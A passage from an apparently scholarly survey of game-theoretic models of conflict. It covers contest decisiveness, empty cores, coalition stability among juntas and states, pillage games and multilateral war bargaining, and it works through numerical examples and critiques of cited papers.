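Applying these thresholds requires a value for α, and few researchers have estimated it from wars. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, fitted Tullock's formula to battle data and estimated α at 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for 188 battles in the Second World War. At 0.70, three equal actors would have a core if fighting cost a lone attacker at least about 5% of the prize. At 3.42, a pair's joint cost would have to be at least about 25% of the prize, though the margin of error around Hwang's estimate allows a threshold anywhere from about 14% to 30%.

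Changes in warfare may not explain the whole gap between the two estimates. Hwang measured strength by the number of soldiers in the seventeenth-century battles and by a ratio of estimated combat power in the later ones. Headcounts leave out much of what wins battles, and a poor measure of strength makes outcomes look more random than they are. Jia and Skaperdas warn that the data that include the later battles could make victory look too predictable, because military historians rated factors such as morale when they already knew who had won. Jia and Skaperdas also cite evidence that this bias is not severe.

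Both estimates also concern battles, most of which lasted a day or two, whereas a coalition that wants the prize has to win a war. Luck tends to even out if a war consists of many battles. At α = 0.70, two equal actors fighting together win 62% of battles against an equal third. If the war goes to whichever side wins more of nine independent battles, the pair wins it about 77% of the time, as if α were about 1.8. The threat would then come from pairs again, and deterring them would take a joint cost of about a tenth of the prize.

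### Groups that choose how hard to fight

So far, each actor's strength has been fixed. In *Multiple Threats to Peace*, Ray lets groups choose their effort, and small groups then become dangerous. A group containing a fraction m of the population can fight everyone else, and its chance of victory is its share of the total effort. Contributing effort r reduces a member's payoff by r^θ/θ, where θ is greater than 1, so each extra unit of effort reduces the payoff by more than the last. (Ray writes this exponent as α, but it is unrelated to decisiveness.) The leader of each side chooses the effort that is best for that side as a whole.

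Suppose the prize is private, such as oil revenue that the winners divide among themselves. If a fifth of the population fights the other four-fifths, victory is worth four times as much per head to the smaller side. With quadratic costs (θ = 2), each of its members contributes twice as much effort as an opponent does. The two sides' total efforts are in the ratio 0.2 × 2 to 0.8 × 1, so the smaller side wins with probability 1/3. Its effort cost is equivalent to 1/9 of the prize, so its expected gain is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9.

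For other group sizes and cost exponents, the chance of victory is

p = m^k / (m^k + (1 − m)^k), where k = 1 − 1/θ.

This is Tullock's formula, with population in place of strength and k in place of α. Because k is always below 1, the threat in Ray's model comes from small groups, for the same reason that it comes from single actors when decisiveness is low. If fighting destroys none of the prize, the group expects a share of kp + (1 − k)p², net of its effort.

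Society can easily make peace with any one such group. The other four-fifths of the population expect 5/9 of the prize from a war, so both sides prefer any settlement that gives the group between 2/9 and 4/9 to war. But if society consists of five equal groups, each can expect 2/9 from fighting and only 1/5 on average from peace. Their demands add up to 10/9 of the prize, so any division would leave at least one group better off fighting. A peaceful division could satisfy all five only if war destroyed at least a tenth of the prize.

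Ray's general theorem uses balanced collections, as the Bondareva–Shapley theorem does, with people in place of actors. He proves that if each group in some balanced collection is small enough to gain from fighting under an equal division, no division is safe from every group. With quadratic costs and no destruction, a group is small enough if it contains less than a quarter of the population.

Balance matters because society might otherwise buy off a few people who belong to every threatening group. If the poor all live in the north, for example, one transfer can deal with both class and regional conflict. When five separate groups together include everyone, no one belongs to all of them, so this approach is unavailable.

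The groups need not include everyone, since those outside them could be left with nothing. Ray writes that six separate groups, each with a tenth of the population, are enough to rule out peace. But by his formula, six such groups together want only 0.94 of the prize, so seven are needed.

The result is weaker when the cost of effort rises more steeply. At θ = 3, the five groups' demands add up to 1.08 instead of 1.11. As θ grows further, everyone contributes nearly the same effort, each group's chance approaches its share of the population, and the total demand falls towards 1.

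### Private prizes and public goods

Small groups lose their extra incentive to fight if the winners use the prize to provide a public good for their own group, such as official status for its religion. If the opposing side also has a good that all its members value, members of both sides fight equally hard, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the population.

In peacetime, society can produce the good that the largest group wants and compensate everyone else with money. Suppose a fifth of the population considers fighting and the other four-fifths want the same public good. If each person values their own group's good at 1 and the costs of fighting are quadratic, fighting is worth 0.12 per head to the smaller group, while peace can give everyone at least 0.8.

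This contrast depends heavily on the assumption that everyone outside a group can organise around a good of their own. Suppose instead that society has five equal groups, each with a different religion. If four of them defeat the fifth, only one of the four gets its religion, so victory is worth a quarter as much per head to them as to the lone group. The lone group's members again fight twice as hard and win a third of the time. Each group can expect 2/9 per head from fighting, while peace offers 1/5 on average. These figures are the same as for oil revenue, so public goods are just as dangerous in this case.

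The distinction has some empirical support. In *Groups in Conflict*, Ray and Mayoral (2017) built a worldwide dataset of ethnic groups to test whether small groups tend to fight over private prizes such as oil and large groups over public ones such as political power. The data largely supported both predictions. But the test covers only which groups fight, and a group may fight even where some division would have satisfied everyone.

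A single minority can also pose more than one threat. Morelli and Rohner (2010) study a minority that can try either to secede or to seize the central government. They find that sometimes no bargain can deter both, even when there are no obstacles to negotiation. The risk is greatest when the minority's homeland is rich in natural resources and secession is much easier than taking over the state.

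### Whether the others stay united

In Ray's model, a group that starts a war faces everyone else as a single opponent. He conjectures that his results would hold if the others could split up, but applying his formulas to five equal groups suggests otherwise. After one group has broken away, each of the four that remain together can expect about 0.14 of the prize. A second group can raise its expectation to about 0.16 by leaving too. Each remaining group then gains by leaving in turn, until all five fight separately and each expects only 0.12. A group that foresees this would do better to accept a fifth of the prize than to break away.

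*When does universal peace prevail?*, by Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran, reaches the same conclusion in a more general model of contests. A player has a reason to leave a universal peace only if it expects everyone else to stay. When players form coalitions one after another, universal peace is the only outcome.

Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, compares defection when the remaining players stay together with defection when they split up. In his model, effort has a constant marginal cost and each member of a coalition chooses its own effort. With three equal players and a private prize, his formulas give a lone defector 4/9 of the prize if the other two stay together, but only 1/9 if they split up. An equal peace gives each player 1/3, so a player gains by defecting only if the other two stay together. The cautious definition of coalition value assigns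 the defector only the guaranteed 1/9, and therefore does not reflect the incentive to defect when the others are likely to stay together.

The defector does so well against a united pair because each ally would get only half of any winnings and so leaves some of the fighting to the other. The allies therefore expect only 1/9 each, which gives two players no reason to attack the third. By contrast, pairs are the main threat when strengths are fixed and α is above 1.

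Esteban and Sákovics (2003), in *Olson vs. Coase*, also find that no two of three players want to ally when each player chooses its own effort and allies must fight each other after a joint victory. They call the usual assumption that joining forces never loses value "suspect".

Their result applies to allies whose efforts simply add up. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, find that alliances can form again if each ally's effort makes the other's moderately more effective. In *Stag hunt contests and alliance formation*, allies who coordinate their efforts against a common target can sometimes expect more from fighting than from a three-way settlement, so the ability to form alliances can cause a conflict. An army and a navy that need each other, for example, may therefore threaten a settlement more than soldiers who only add to each other's numbers.

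### When nobody knows how costly fighting will be

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Social decision rules are not immune to conflict*, ask whether a fixed rule could keep the peace if its designer did not know exactly how costly fighting would be. Each player wants a different outcome, such as a public facility in its own town, and values that outcome at 1 and all others at 0. A planner knows how strong each player is, where the strengths add up to 1, and uses them to assign each player a chance of getting its way. If the players reject the rule, they all fight one another. A player's chance of winning is then its effort multiplied by its strength, as a share of the total for all players. Effort r costs r^θ/θ, as in Ray's later model, but the planner does not know θ. (Esteban and Ray, too, call this exponent α.)

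A rule is immune to conflict if every player does at least as well under it as by fighting, for all strengths and values of θ. With two players, the planner can give each one a chance of getting the prize equal to its strength. The two would always choose the same effort in a fight, so they would have the same chances as under the rule but would also have to exert effort.

With four or more players, no rule is immune. The proof has two steps:

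- When θ is very large, effort costs almost nothing up to a level of about 1 and becomes prohibitively expensive beyond it. Unless some player's chance of winning shrinks to zero, all players contribute about 1 and win with a probability equal to their strength. Their expected payoffs add up to almost the whole prize, which leaves the planner no room to give anyone less, so the rule must match each player's strength exactly. (If a player's chance does shrink to zero, no rule is immune, because that player would expect something from fighting at any lower θ.)
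- At lower values of θ, a strong player that faces several weak ones can expect more from fighting than its share of the total strength. The weak players have little chance of winning, so they put in less effort. The strong player therefore rejects the only rule that could have worked.

For example, suppose one player has 3/4 of the total strength, three others have 1/12 each, and θ = 2. In a fight, the strong player wins about 83% of the time and expends effort equivalent to 0.07, so it can expect about 0.759, slightly more than the 0.75 it would get under the rule. The gain is larger when the opposition is more fragmented. A player with half the total strength that faces ten others with a twentieth each can expect about 0.635 from fighting, compared with 0.5 under the rule.

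Esteban and Ray leave the case of three equally motivated players open. If players can differ in how much they value their preferred outcome, the impossibility also holds for three players.

This problem differs from an empty core because the threat comes from single players, and nobody forms a coalition. For any known value of θ, the planner could find a safe division by giving each player the same chance that it would have in a fight, because the players would then save the cost of fighting. In the example with one strong player and three weak ones, the players' expected payoffs from fighting add up to only about 0.85, which leaves about 0.15 of the prize to share out. However, a division that is safe at one value of θ may fail at another. When the core is empty, no division is safe even if the planner knows every coalition's value exactly.

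Better information could therefore solve the planner's problem. Esteban and Ray assume that the planner does not try to learn θ from the players. They suspect that a safe rule might exist for a small number of players if the planner knew an upper limit on θ.

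## Whether a coalition that overturns a division would hold together

When actors 1 and 2 overturn an equal three-way split, the core test credits each with half the prize. This assumes that they will share the winnings as agreed once they have beaten actor 3. Yet the test also assumes that any two actors can abandon the equal split as soon as they see something better, even if all three agreed to it. The main objection to inferring instability from an empty core is that the test treats agreements between two actors as binding but not agreements among all three.

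The cycle of broken deals disappears if all agreements bind or if none do. If all bind, the first one signed is final, and a pair that signs first keeps half each, much as in Moldovanu's bargaining game, which ends when a coalition forms. If none bind, actors 1 and 2 become armed rivals once actor 3 is excluded, and each can expect only what it could defend against the other.

The asymmetry matters less while the actors are still negotiating, because neither a three-way deal nor a pact between two actors is in force yet. If the core is empty, then whatever three-way deal is proposed, some pair would rather sign a pact of its own. But once a settlement is in force, a pair can overturn it only by fighting a war and then dividing the spoils with nobody to enforce the division.

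Fearon's result about two rivals also applies to the victors. If another war would be costly, some divisions of the prize are better for both than fighting, but which ones depends on the partners' relative strength, not on what they promised each other. Equal partners can settle on half each. If one partner would certainly beat the other at a cost to itself of 6% of the prize, the weaker one can get at most 6%.

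### Whether an empty core is a commitment problem

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that wars over indivisible prizes come from an inability to make binding promises rather than from the indivisibility itself. Two claimants to a throne would both prefer drawing lots to fighting, but the loser would still have an army and might use it.

This diagnosis only partly fits an empty core. Suppose an outside power guarantees the result of a fair draw among equal claimants. That guarantee would be enough with two claimants, but if there were three, two of them could still gain by seizing the throne before the draw and tossing a coin for it. The guarantor would therefore also have to forbid pacts between two claimants.

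The claimants might all accept a ban on pacts if they considered it before any pair had formed. In the opening example of three powers, a pair that fights ends up with 0.94 of the prize. If each pair is equally likely to form and its members share equally, each actor has a two-thirds chance of getting 0.47, for an expected share of about 0.31. A ban would give it a third. But once actors 1 and 2 have paired up, each can expect 0.47 and no longer wants the ban. An empty core is therefore a commitment problem in the broad sense that the actors cannot bind themselves against future alliances. It does not fit Powell's account of the throne, in which everyone able to start a war prefers the same bargain to fighting.

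Ray's work on multiple threats supports this distinction by showing that a credible promise to pay does not guarantee peace without a credible promise not to attack. Society can commit to any transfers in his model, but no division could satisfy the five equal groups in the earlier example, who together wanted 10/9 of the prize. Because the groups remain free to attack, his result leaves open whether peace would hold if they could also commit not to.

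### Partners who would turn on each other

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models a ruling group whose members cannot make binding commitments. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition with more than half of the total can permanently eliminate everyone else. The survivors share the prize in proportion to their power because they cannot bind themselves to any other split. A coalition with more than half of the remaining power can then eliminate the other survivors.

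Suppose that three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two can eliminate the third, but no pair would last:

- 3 and 4 can eliminate 5, but 4 would then eliminate 3.
- 3 and 5 can eliminate 4, but 5 would then eliminate 3.
- 4 and 5 can eliminate 3, but 5 would then eliminate 4.

The weaker partner in each pair refuses because it foresees that the stronger one would later take its share. Member 4, for example, holds a third of the prize in peace and would hold 4/9 in a partnership with 5, but only until 5 took everything. All three therefore stay, with shares of 25%, 33% and 42%.

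Acemoglu and colleagues also state this result in terms of the core. They allow a coalition to propose only divisions that would survive further eliminations, and the core then contains only the peaceful division. Under the usual definition, every pair could take the whole prize, so the core would be empty. The actors' powers are the same under both definitions, which differ only in what partners can promise each other.

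A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller coalition that is both self-enforcing and strong enough to eliminate the other members. This rule is applied to the smallest coalitions first. A coalition of one is always self-enforcing, and a coalition of two is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal in power. A coalition of three unequal members is self-enforcing if no member is stronger than the other two combined.

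Polborn and Polborn give an example with four members, whose powers are 20, 11, 7 and 3. The total is 41, so member 20 is just short of a majority and could win with any partner. But it would then be stronger than all its remaining partners combined. If it joined 11 and 7 to eliminate 3, for instance, it could then eliminate both of them, because their combined power is only 18. So nobody will join it. The only winning coalition without it is 11, 7 and 3, with a combined power of 21. But 11 would then outweigh 7 and 3, who have 10 together, so those two refuse. No coalition can safely attack, so all four remain.

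A small change in power could end this peace. If the weakest member's power rose from 3 to 5, it and the member with power 7 could together hold off the member with power 11. These three would then form a self-enforcing coalition and could safely eliminate the strongest member, whose power is 20. If the strongest member's power rose to 22 instead, it could eliminate the other three by itself.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a self-enforcing coalition under majority rule always stops being self-enforcing if it gains or loses one member. For example, if a member with power 10 joins three members with powers 3, 4 and 5, the original three eliminate the newcomer. Small changes in members' power usually don't affect whether a coalition is self-enforcing. If the members are nearly equal in power, a coalition can be self-enforcing only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 3,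 7 or 15.

Making it harder to win doesn't necessarily help either, although in the usual core of a contest among equals, requiring more actors than a bare majority lowers the penalty needed for stability. Suppose three members have power 3, 4 and 5, and winning requires more than 58% of the total power instead of more than 50%. Members 3 and 4 together have 58.3%, so they can still eliminate 5. But member 4 has only 57.1% of the pair's power, so it can no longer eliminate 3 afterwards. The peace among the three collapses because 3 and 4 can now safely join against 5.

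Two members with exactly equal power can also gain by overturning a division without a binding agreement. If any two of three equal members eliminate the third, neither survivor can eliminate the other, and each holds half instead of a third. The third member need not be equal to the other two, as Polborn and Polborn show with powers of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The two weaker members can eliminate the strongest and then either share the prize or fight at even odds. Both options are worth 0.5 to each of them, compared with 0.3 in peace. The equal split in the standard example of an empty core is therefore unstable even if coalition members cannot commit to an agreement.

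The lack of binding agreements does, however, stop the cycle of overturned divisions. Suppose that actors 1 and 2 hold half each and actor 3, still armed, holds nothing. Under the usual definition of the core, actor 3 can win over actor 2 by offering it three-quarters of the prize. Without a binding agreement, that offer is not credible, because actors 2 and 3 would be equals after defeating actor 1, and actor 3 would have no reason to accept a quarter. Actor 2 can count on only half, which it already has. The only divisions that no pair would overturn are then the three in the classic stable set, in which one pair shares the prize equally.

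Acemoglu and colleagues set exact ties aside because almost any change in power removes them. In their model, powers of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 make all three members safe, since the stronger of any two is certain to win. It's hard to believe that a 1% advantage would deter a real army so strongly. The model also gives members a reason to disarm. If the powers are 3, 4 and 5, the member with 4 can give up one unit to match the member with 3, and the two can then eliminate the strongest and keep half each. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that members might "give up their guns" to become acceptable partners.

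### Contests in which holdings are power

A partner's power may also change during the contest, because an actor that captures territory or money can use it in the next fight. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) introduced pillage games to study this possibility. In a pillage game, any coalition can take wealth from a less powerful one at no cost and with certain success, while actors who would neither gain nor lose stay neutral. A coalition has no fixed value v(S), because its power depends on how much its members currently hold.

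In the version called "wealth is power", a coalition's power is simply its members' total wealth. Jung (2008), in *Spatial Pillage Game*, gives a short proof that each actor in a core division must have everything, exactly half or nothing:

- If an actor has something but less than half, the others together have more than half and can take it.
- If an actor has more than half but not everything, it can take the rest from the others.
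- If one actor has everything, or two have half each, no coalition is strong enough to take anything.

The core is therefore not empty, but it contains only divisions in which one actor owns everything or two actors own half each. Jordan (2003), in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, finds the same core in a related game where any coalition with more than half the wealth can take everything.

Partners in this game can solve their trust problem by choosing how to divide the loot. Suppose three actors hold 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12 of the prize, the same proportions as in the stable example with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The two richest can take the third actor's 3/12, with 1/12 going to the first and 2/12 to the second. Each then has half and neither can rob the other, whereas the same pair could not trust each other when power was fixed.

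Jordan's stable set is larger than the core and contains every division in which each actor holds nothing, everything, or a share reached by repeated halving (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on). For three actors, this adds the division (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to the core divisions. If actor 3 stays neutral, actor 1 can overturn this division by taking actor 2's quarter, which leads to (3/4, 0, 1/4). Actor 1 is then strong enough to take actor 3's quarter as well. If actor 3 foresees this, it sides with actor 2 from the start. Together they hold 1/2, the same as actor 1, so the attack fails.

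The argument depends on actor 3 being able to intervene before it has lost anything. Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, instead allow only those who gain or lose in the current move to resist it. Actor 1 can then rob the other two one at a time, and when all the actors look ahead to the final outcome, the only stable set is the core. Foresight therefore protects the division only if actor 3 is also free to intervene before it is robbed.

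Dutta and Vohra also examine four actors with a quarter each. Two of them can take everything from a third and split it equally, which gives them 3/8 each. They could then rob the fourth actor together and finish with half each. But either partner would do better to rob the fourth actor alone, which would give it 5/8 and enough power to take its partner's 3/8 too. Neither will join the first attack if it expects the other to do this, so the equal division survives unless partners can count on each other to finish the plan together.

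Fear of what would follow a seizure can sometimes protect an indivisible prize as well. Chaturvedi (2021), in *Stability and efficiency in a model of production and pillage*, considers a productive asset that a society cannot divide and whose ownership no court can enforce. If a group seizes the asset, all but one of its members might join the rest of society to take it back, leaving the remaining member worse off than before the seizure. Chaturvedi proves that, under a wide range of conditions, this prospect is enough to sustain some efficient arrangements. The proof uses a lenient standard of stability, under which an attack is deterred if it could lead to a bad outcome for one of the attackers. Dutta and Vohra object that, under this standard, actors can be deterred by responses that nobody would rationally choose.

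### Numbers and wealth together

The core can be empty if actors have some strength that doesn't depend on their wealth. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) discusses a game in which a coalition's power is its wealth plus a fixed amount v for each member. If v is even slightly above zero, a division into two equal halves is no longer stable, because the actor with nothing can join one owner and overpower the other. Ownership of everything by one actor remains stable as long as that actor's power, 1 + v, is at least the other two's combined power, 2v. Once v exceeds 1, no division is stable, so the core is empty.

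The game then works like a majority contest, except that wealth breaks ties between coalitions of equal size. Jordan and Obadia (2015), in *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, find that with three actors the only stable set is the classic one, which consists of the three divisions in which two actors split the prize equally and the third gets nothing. Rowat and Kerber prove that every three-actor pillage game with an empty core has this same stable set if the actors differ only in wealth.

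The tie-breaking rule eliminates the majority contest's other stable sets, in which one actor receives a customary allowance. With an allowance of 0.2, for example, such a set includes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Actor 1 is richer than actor 2 in the first division, so it can impose the second division by force. The set is not stable because one of its divisions can overturn another.

If the actors differ in strength but any two can still beat the third, even when the third owns everything, the only possible stable set is still the three divisions in which two actors each hold half the prize. This set is stable as long as no actor's inherent strength exceeds another's by more than half the prize. If the gap is larger, a strong actor left out of the division could take a weak actor's half without help, and no stable set exists.

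### When one actor holds exactly half

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) distinguish between a world in which no country's existence is threatened and one in which no country's resources are threatened. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose later call these conditions system stability and resource stability in *The Balance of Power*. The distinction matters for an empty core because a coalition may be able to overturn a division without destroying anyone.

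Niou and Ordeshook's *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* models countries that use their resources to fight and have no outside authority to enforce their agreements. In Polborn and Polborn's summary of the model, a distribution of resources is stable only if one country controls exactly half. Unlike in Jordan's games, every country outside an attacking coalition joins the defence.

Suppose that three countries hold 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the total. The largest cannot beat the other two together, and they cannot beat it. The second country would refuse to join the largest in attacking the smallest, because any gain would take the largest past half and let it conquer its partner. The smallest would refuse to join the largest in attacking the second for the same reason. But if the countries hold 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, the two largest can take everything the third has and end up with half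 each.

A threatened country can create this balance by giving some of its resources to one of its attackers. If two of three equal countries are about to attack the third, the victim can hand half of its third to one of them, which makes the holdings 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The country that receives the transfer already has all it could have safely gained from the attack, and the other attacker now needs the victim as an ally, so the victim survives. Nobody has to trust a promise, because the victim makes the transfer at once and the new balance of power gives both attackers reason to leave it alone.

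The balance is hard to maintain in practice because even a small rise in the largest country's share of power would give it a majority. Countries would have to measure power precisely, and a year of uneven economic growth could upset the balance.

### Partners who accept the risk of betrayal

In the model so far, the stronger side always wins. If the outcome of a fight is uncertain, the weaker partner in a coalition has less reason to fear betrayal, because it has some chance of beating the stronger one. Polborn and Polborn add this chance to the model of Acemoglu and colleagues by using Tullock's contest formula, in which α sets how much strength affects the odds of winning. In peacetime, the three members of a junta still share the prize in proportion to their strength, and the losers of a fight leave the game with nothing. In the main version, the only downside of fighting is the risk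 of losing, so after two members defeat the third, at least one of them will want to fight again unless they are equally strong or α is exactly 1.

If members with strengths x and y attack a third with strength z, the member with strength x must win twice. Its chance of ending up with the whole prize is

(x + y)^α / ((x + y)^α + z^α) × x^α / (x^α + y^α).

With three equal members and α = 2, a pair wins the first fight 80% of the time, and each partner then has an even chance of winning the second. Each can expect 40% of the prize, compared with 33% in peace, so they attack even though they know they may later fight each other. Because the partners are equals, the second fight does not lower either partner's expected share.

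Members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 also lose their protection at this level of decisiveness. If members 4 and 5 attack member 3, they win 90% of the time, and member 4 then beats member 5 in 39% of cases. Member 4 can therefore expect 35.1% of the prize, slightly more than the 33.3% it has in peace. It would not accept this partnership if member 5 were certain to win the second fight.

At α = 5, no pair would agree to attack, because higher decisiveness makes betrayal more dangerous. Member 4 can expect only 25% from the same partnership, so it refuses. Member 3 would also refuse to join 4 against 5, because its expected share would fall from 25% to 16%.

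Even so, member 4 can start a war by itself. If it attacks 5, member 3 can no longer choose peace, because the winner will attack it next. Member 3 expects 10% of the prize if it stays out and 16% if it helps 4, so it joins 4. Member 4 then expects 68%, about twice its peacetime share. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a weak partner's refusal keeps the peace only because members must agree to an attack before it begins. Refusal offers much less protection if one member can start a war that forces the others to choose sides.

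Polborn and Polborn find that threats of both kinds leave few stable juntas:

- When α is below 1, no junta is stable.
- When α is above 1, no junta is stable if one member is stronger than the other two combined or if all three are nearly equal.
- When α is only slightly above 1, the stable cases have two weaker members of similar strength who together are barely stronger than the strongest.
- When α is above about 20, practically no junta is stable.

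One stable case has strengths of 0.245, 0.265 and 0.49 at α = 1.2. The weakest member could expect 24.4% of the prize from joining the middle one against the strongest, barely less than the 24.5% it gets in peace. The strongest could expect 47% from fighting the other two one at a time, less than its 49% in peace, so it has no reason to attack either. A slight change in the strengths would upset this peace.

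The paper also reports stable juntas at higher values of α, but at least one of its examples appears to be mistaken. It describes a junta with strengths of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 as stable at α = 2.2. Under the model's rules, however, the strongest member would gain by attacking the middle one. The weakest would stay out, since it could expect 3.5% of the prize that way and only 2.3% by joining the middle member. The strongest could then expect about 60%, compared with 50% in peace. Stable juntas may therefore be even rarer than the paper suggests, and they may require fighting to be less decisive.

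These results also do not show that the core is empty. Polborn and Polborn test only one division for each junta, the one proportional to strength, and do not let members offer each other concessions to prevent an attack. A different division might sometimes remove the reason to attack. But their test also favors peace in one respect, because each member compares an attack with lasting peace and ignores the possibility that someone else might attack first. The paper proves that no additional juntas become stable if members take turns deciding whether to attack.

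Under the core, a cost of fighting that applies to every coalition can only make a division safer. In this model, however, costs can make an attack on the third actor more attractive if they also keep the victors from fighting each other.

Polborn and Polborn illustrate this with the same strengths of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 at α = 2.2. If fighting destroys none of the prize and the strongest member attacks the weakest, the middle member helps the weakest because it would otherwise be next. The outcome changes if each battle destroys a fraction of the prize equal to the weaker side's chance of winning. A fight between the strongest and the weakest then destroys less than 3%, but one between the strongest and the middle member would destroy 38%. The middle member can safely stay out, even without a binding agreement, because the strongest would rather share the prize with it than fight such a destructive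 war. The strongest attacks the weakest and can expect about 52% of the original prize, up from 50%.

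## Bargaining models of war among three states

Polborn and Polborn fix the peacetime division and ask which members of a junta would attack it. Bargaining models of war also specify where an offer comes from, who can reject it by force, and who can join a war that others have started. Their results differ on whether three fully informed states ever need to fight. In Gallop's model they sometimes do, even though a settlement that all three accept is certain to last. In *Multilateral War Bargaining*, Krainin (2014) finds that three such states always avoid war.

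### Three states and one policy

In Gallop's model, states dispute a policy that will affect all of them, such as the future of Iran's nuclear program. Policies lie on a line, and each state has an ideal point on it. A state's loss is the distance between the final policy and its ideal point, plus the cost of any war it fights. Every state knows the others' ideal points, strengths and costs of war.

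Gallop generates the offer by a rule that favors peace, rather than having a state propose it, so that a greedy proposer cannot be the cause of a war. If there are policies that all three states would accept, the offer is the median of these. Otherwise, it is the middle state's ideal point. The states then decide simultaneously whether to accept or to attack one of the others. If only two are at war, the third can join or stay out. Each state fights for itself, its chance of winning is its share of the total strength on the battlefield, and the winner imposes its ideal policy.

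Suppose that the states' ideal points are 0, 0.2 and 1, their strengths are 1, 1 and 3, and war reduces each participant's payoff by 0.1. Assume for now that no state can join a war between the other two.

State 1 would rather fight state 2 than state 3. Fighting state 2 gives it an even chance of a policy of 0 instead of 0.2, so its average loss is 0.1 from the policy and 0.1 from the fighting. It therefore accepts no policy above 0.2. State 3 has a 75% chance of winning against either opponent. If it could attack only state 1, it would reject any policy below 0.65. Being able to attack state 2 raises that minimum to 0.70, because a defeat would then lead to a policy of 0.2 instead of 0. No policy is both at most 0.2 and at least 0.70, so at least one state will attack whatever the offer.

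Fearon's argument for two rivals fails here because states 1 and 3 compare the offer with different wars. Two rivals compare it with the same war, and because fighting is costly, both prefer some agreements around that war's average result to fighting. Here, a war between states 1 and 2 would lead to an average policy of 0.1, and one between states 2 and 3 to an average of 0.8. The combined costs of states 1 and 3 are only 0.2, too small to close the 0.7 gap.

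### When entry prevents a war and when it widens one

These states would join each other's wars. The table compares the outsider's expected loss from staying out with its loss from joining, including losses from the fighting itself.

| War between | Outsider | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 1 and 2 | State 3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| States 1 and 3 | State 2 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
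| States 2 and 3 | State 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Any attack would therefore grow into a three-way war. State 1 can no longer fight state 2 alone, and since it would lose 0.74 in a three-way war, it accepts any policy up to 0.74. State 3 accepts any policy of at least 0.54, and state 2 accepts any policy up to 0.82. All three states therefore accept any policy between 0.54 and 0.74, which prevents war, and Gallop's rule selects 0.64.

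That figure is also the average policy that a three-way war would produce. If every possible attack leads to the same war, the average result of that war is always an acceptable offer. A state at either end of the line loses as much from the average policy as it would lose on average from the war's outcome, a state in the middle loses no more, and all three save the cost of fighting. War can therefore occur in this model only if different attacks lead to different wars.

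Gallop uses Taiwan as an example of successful deterrence. In his account, no policy would satisfy all of China, Taiwan and the United States if China could fight Taiwan alone, but China tolerates a moderate policy because it expects the United States to intervene.

Deterrence fails in another of his examples, where the ideal points are 0, 0.1 and 1, the strengths are 1, 3 and 1, and the costs are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. State 3 would join a war between states 1 and 2, which raises the highest policy that state 1 accepts from 0.175 to 0.36. But state 2's cost is too high for it to join a war between states 1 and 3, so state 3 can count on fighting state 1 alone and accepts nothing below 0.40. The threat of entry narrows the gap between these two limits, but no policy is acceptable to both states 1 and 3.

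The offer is then 0.1, and state 3 prefers attacking state 1 to accepting it. State 1 expects this and does better by attacking state 2, the strongest state, at the same time. A victory for state 2 would hurt state 1 very little, so state 1's expected loss falls from 0.60 to 0.36. All three states end up fighting, including one that had received its ideal policy. Gallop also proves that a war can stay between two states if the outsider would lose too much by entering.

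Payments could have prevented the three-way war in this example, although the states in Gallop's model cannot make them. At a policy of 0.1, state 3 loses 0.9, compared with 0.6 if it fights state 1 alone. States 1 and 2 could together pay it slightly more than 0.3 and still be much better off than in a war. Payments would not have helped in the earlier example if outsiders had been unable to join. The three states would then have tolerated losses of only 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 0.7, but their losses add up to at least 1 under any policy.

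Gallop also considers allies who fight better together than their separate strengths imply. A small bonus for fighting together leaves his results unchanged, and a very large one restores the guaranteed peace of the two-state model. In the earlier finding, such a bonus gave two of three equal actors their reason to attack. The results differ because Gallop tests an offer against attacks by one state at a time, whereas the core test also allows two states to plan an attack together. In his model, the bonus mainly makes an outsider more dangerous when it joins the defense.

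In his simulations, about 1.1% of the 6,888,000 combinations of ideal points, strengths and costs led to war. War was generally more common when the ideal points were far apart and when the states were close to equal in strength. The percentage depends on which combinations he chose to include, so it is not an estimate of how often real disputes lead to war.

### A divisible prize under the same rules

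Gallop reports that the danger disappears if the three states divide a good instead of choosing a policy. With full information and binding agreements, some division is always better for all of them than war. (The sentence stating this result mistakenly ends with "prefer to go to war", but he presents the result as the opposite of his finding about policy.) In his doctoral dissertation, *Dyads, Rationalist Explanations for War, and the Theoretical Underpinnings of IR Theory*, Gallop (2015) extends the analysis to any number of states and also finds disputes over territory significantly more peaceful than disputes over policy.

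Dividing the prize in proportion to strength shows why. States with strengths of 1, 1 and 3 get shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. In a three-way war, state 3 would win the whole prize 60% of the time, so on average it would gain nothing and would suffer the losses of fighting. If it fought state 1 alone for their combined share of 0.8, it would have a 75% chance of winning, which again averages 0.6. Likewise, no other state gains on average by fighting any opponent.

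State 3's chance of winning would still be 60% if the winner of a two-state war could also take the outsider's share. Against state 1 alone, it would have a 75% chance of the whole prize. But state 2 would join the war, because it would lose everything by staying out, while joining would give it a 20% chance of the prize at a cost of 0.1.

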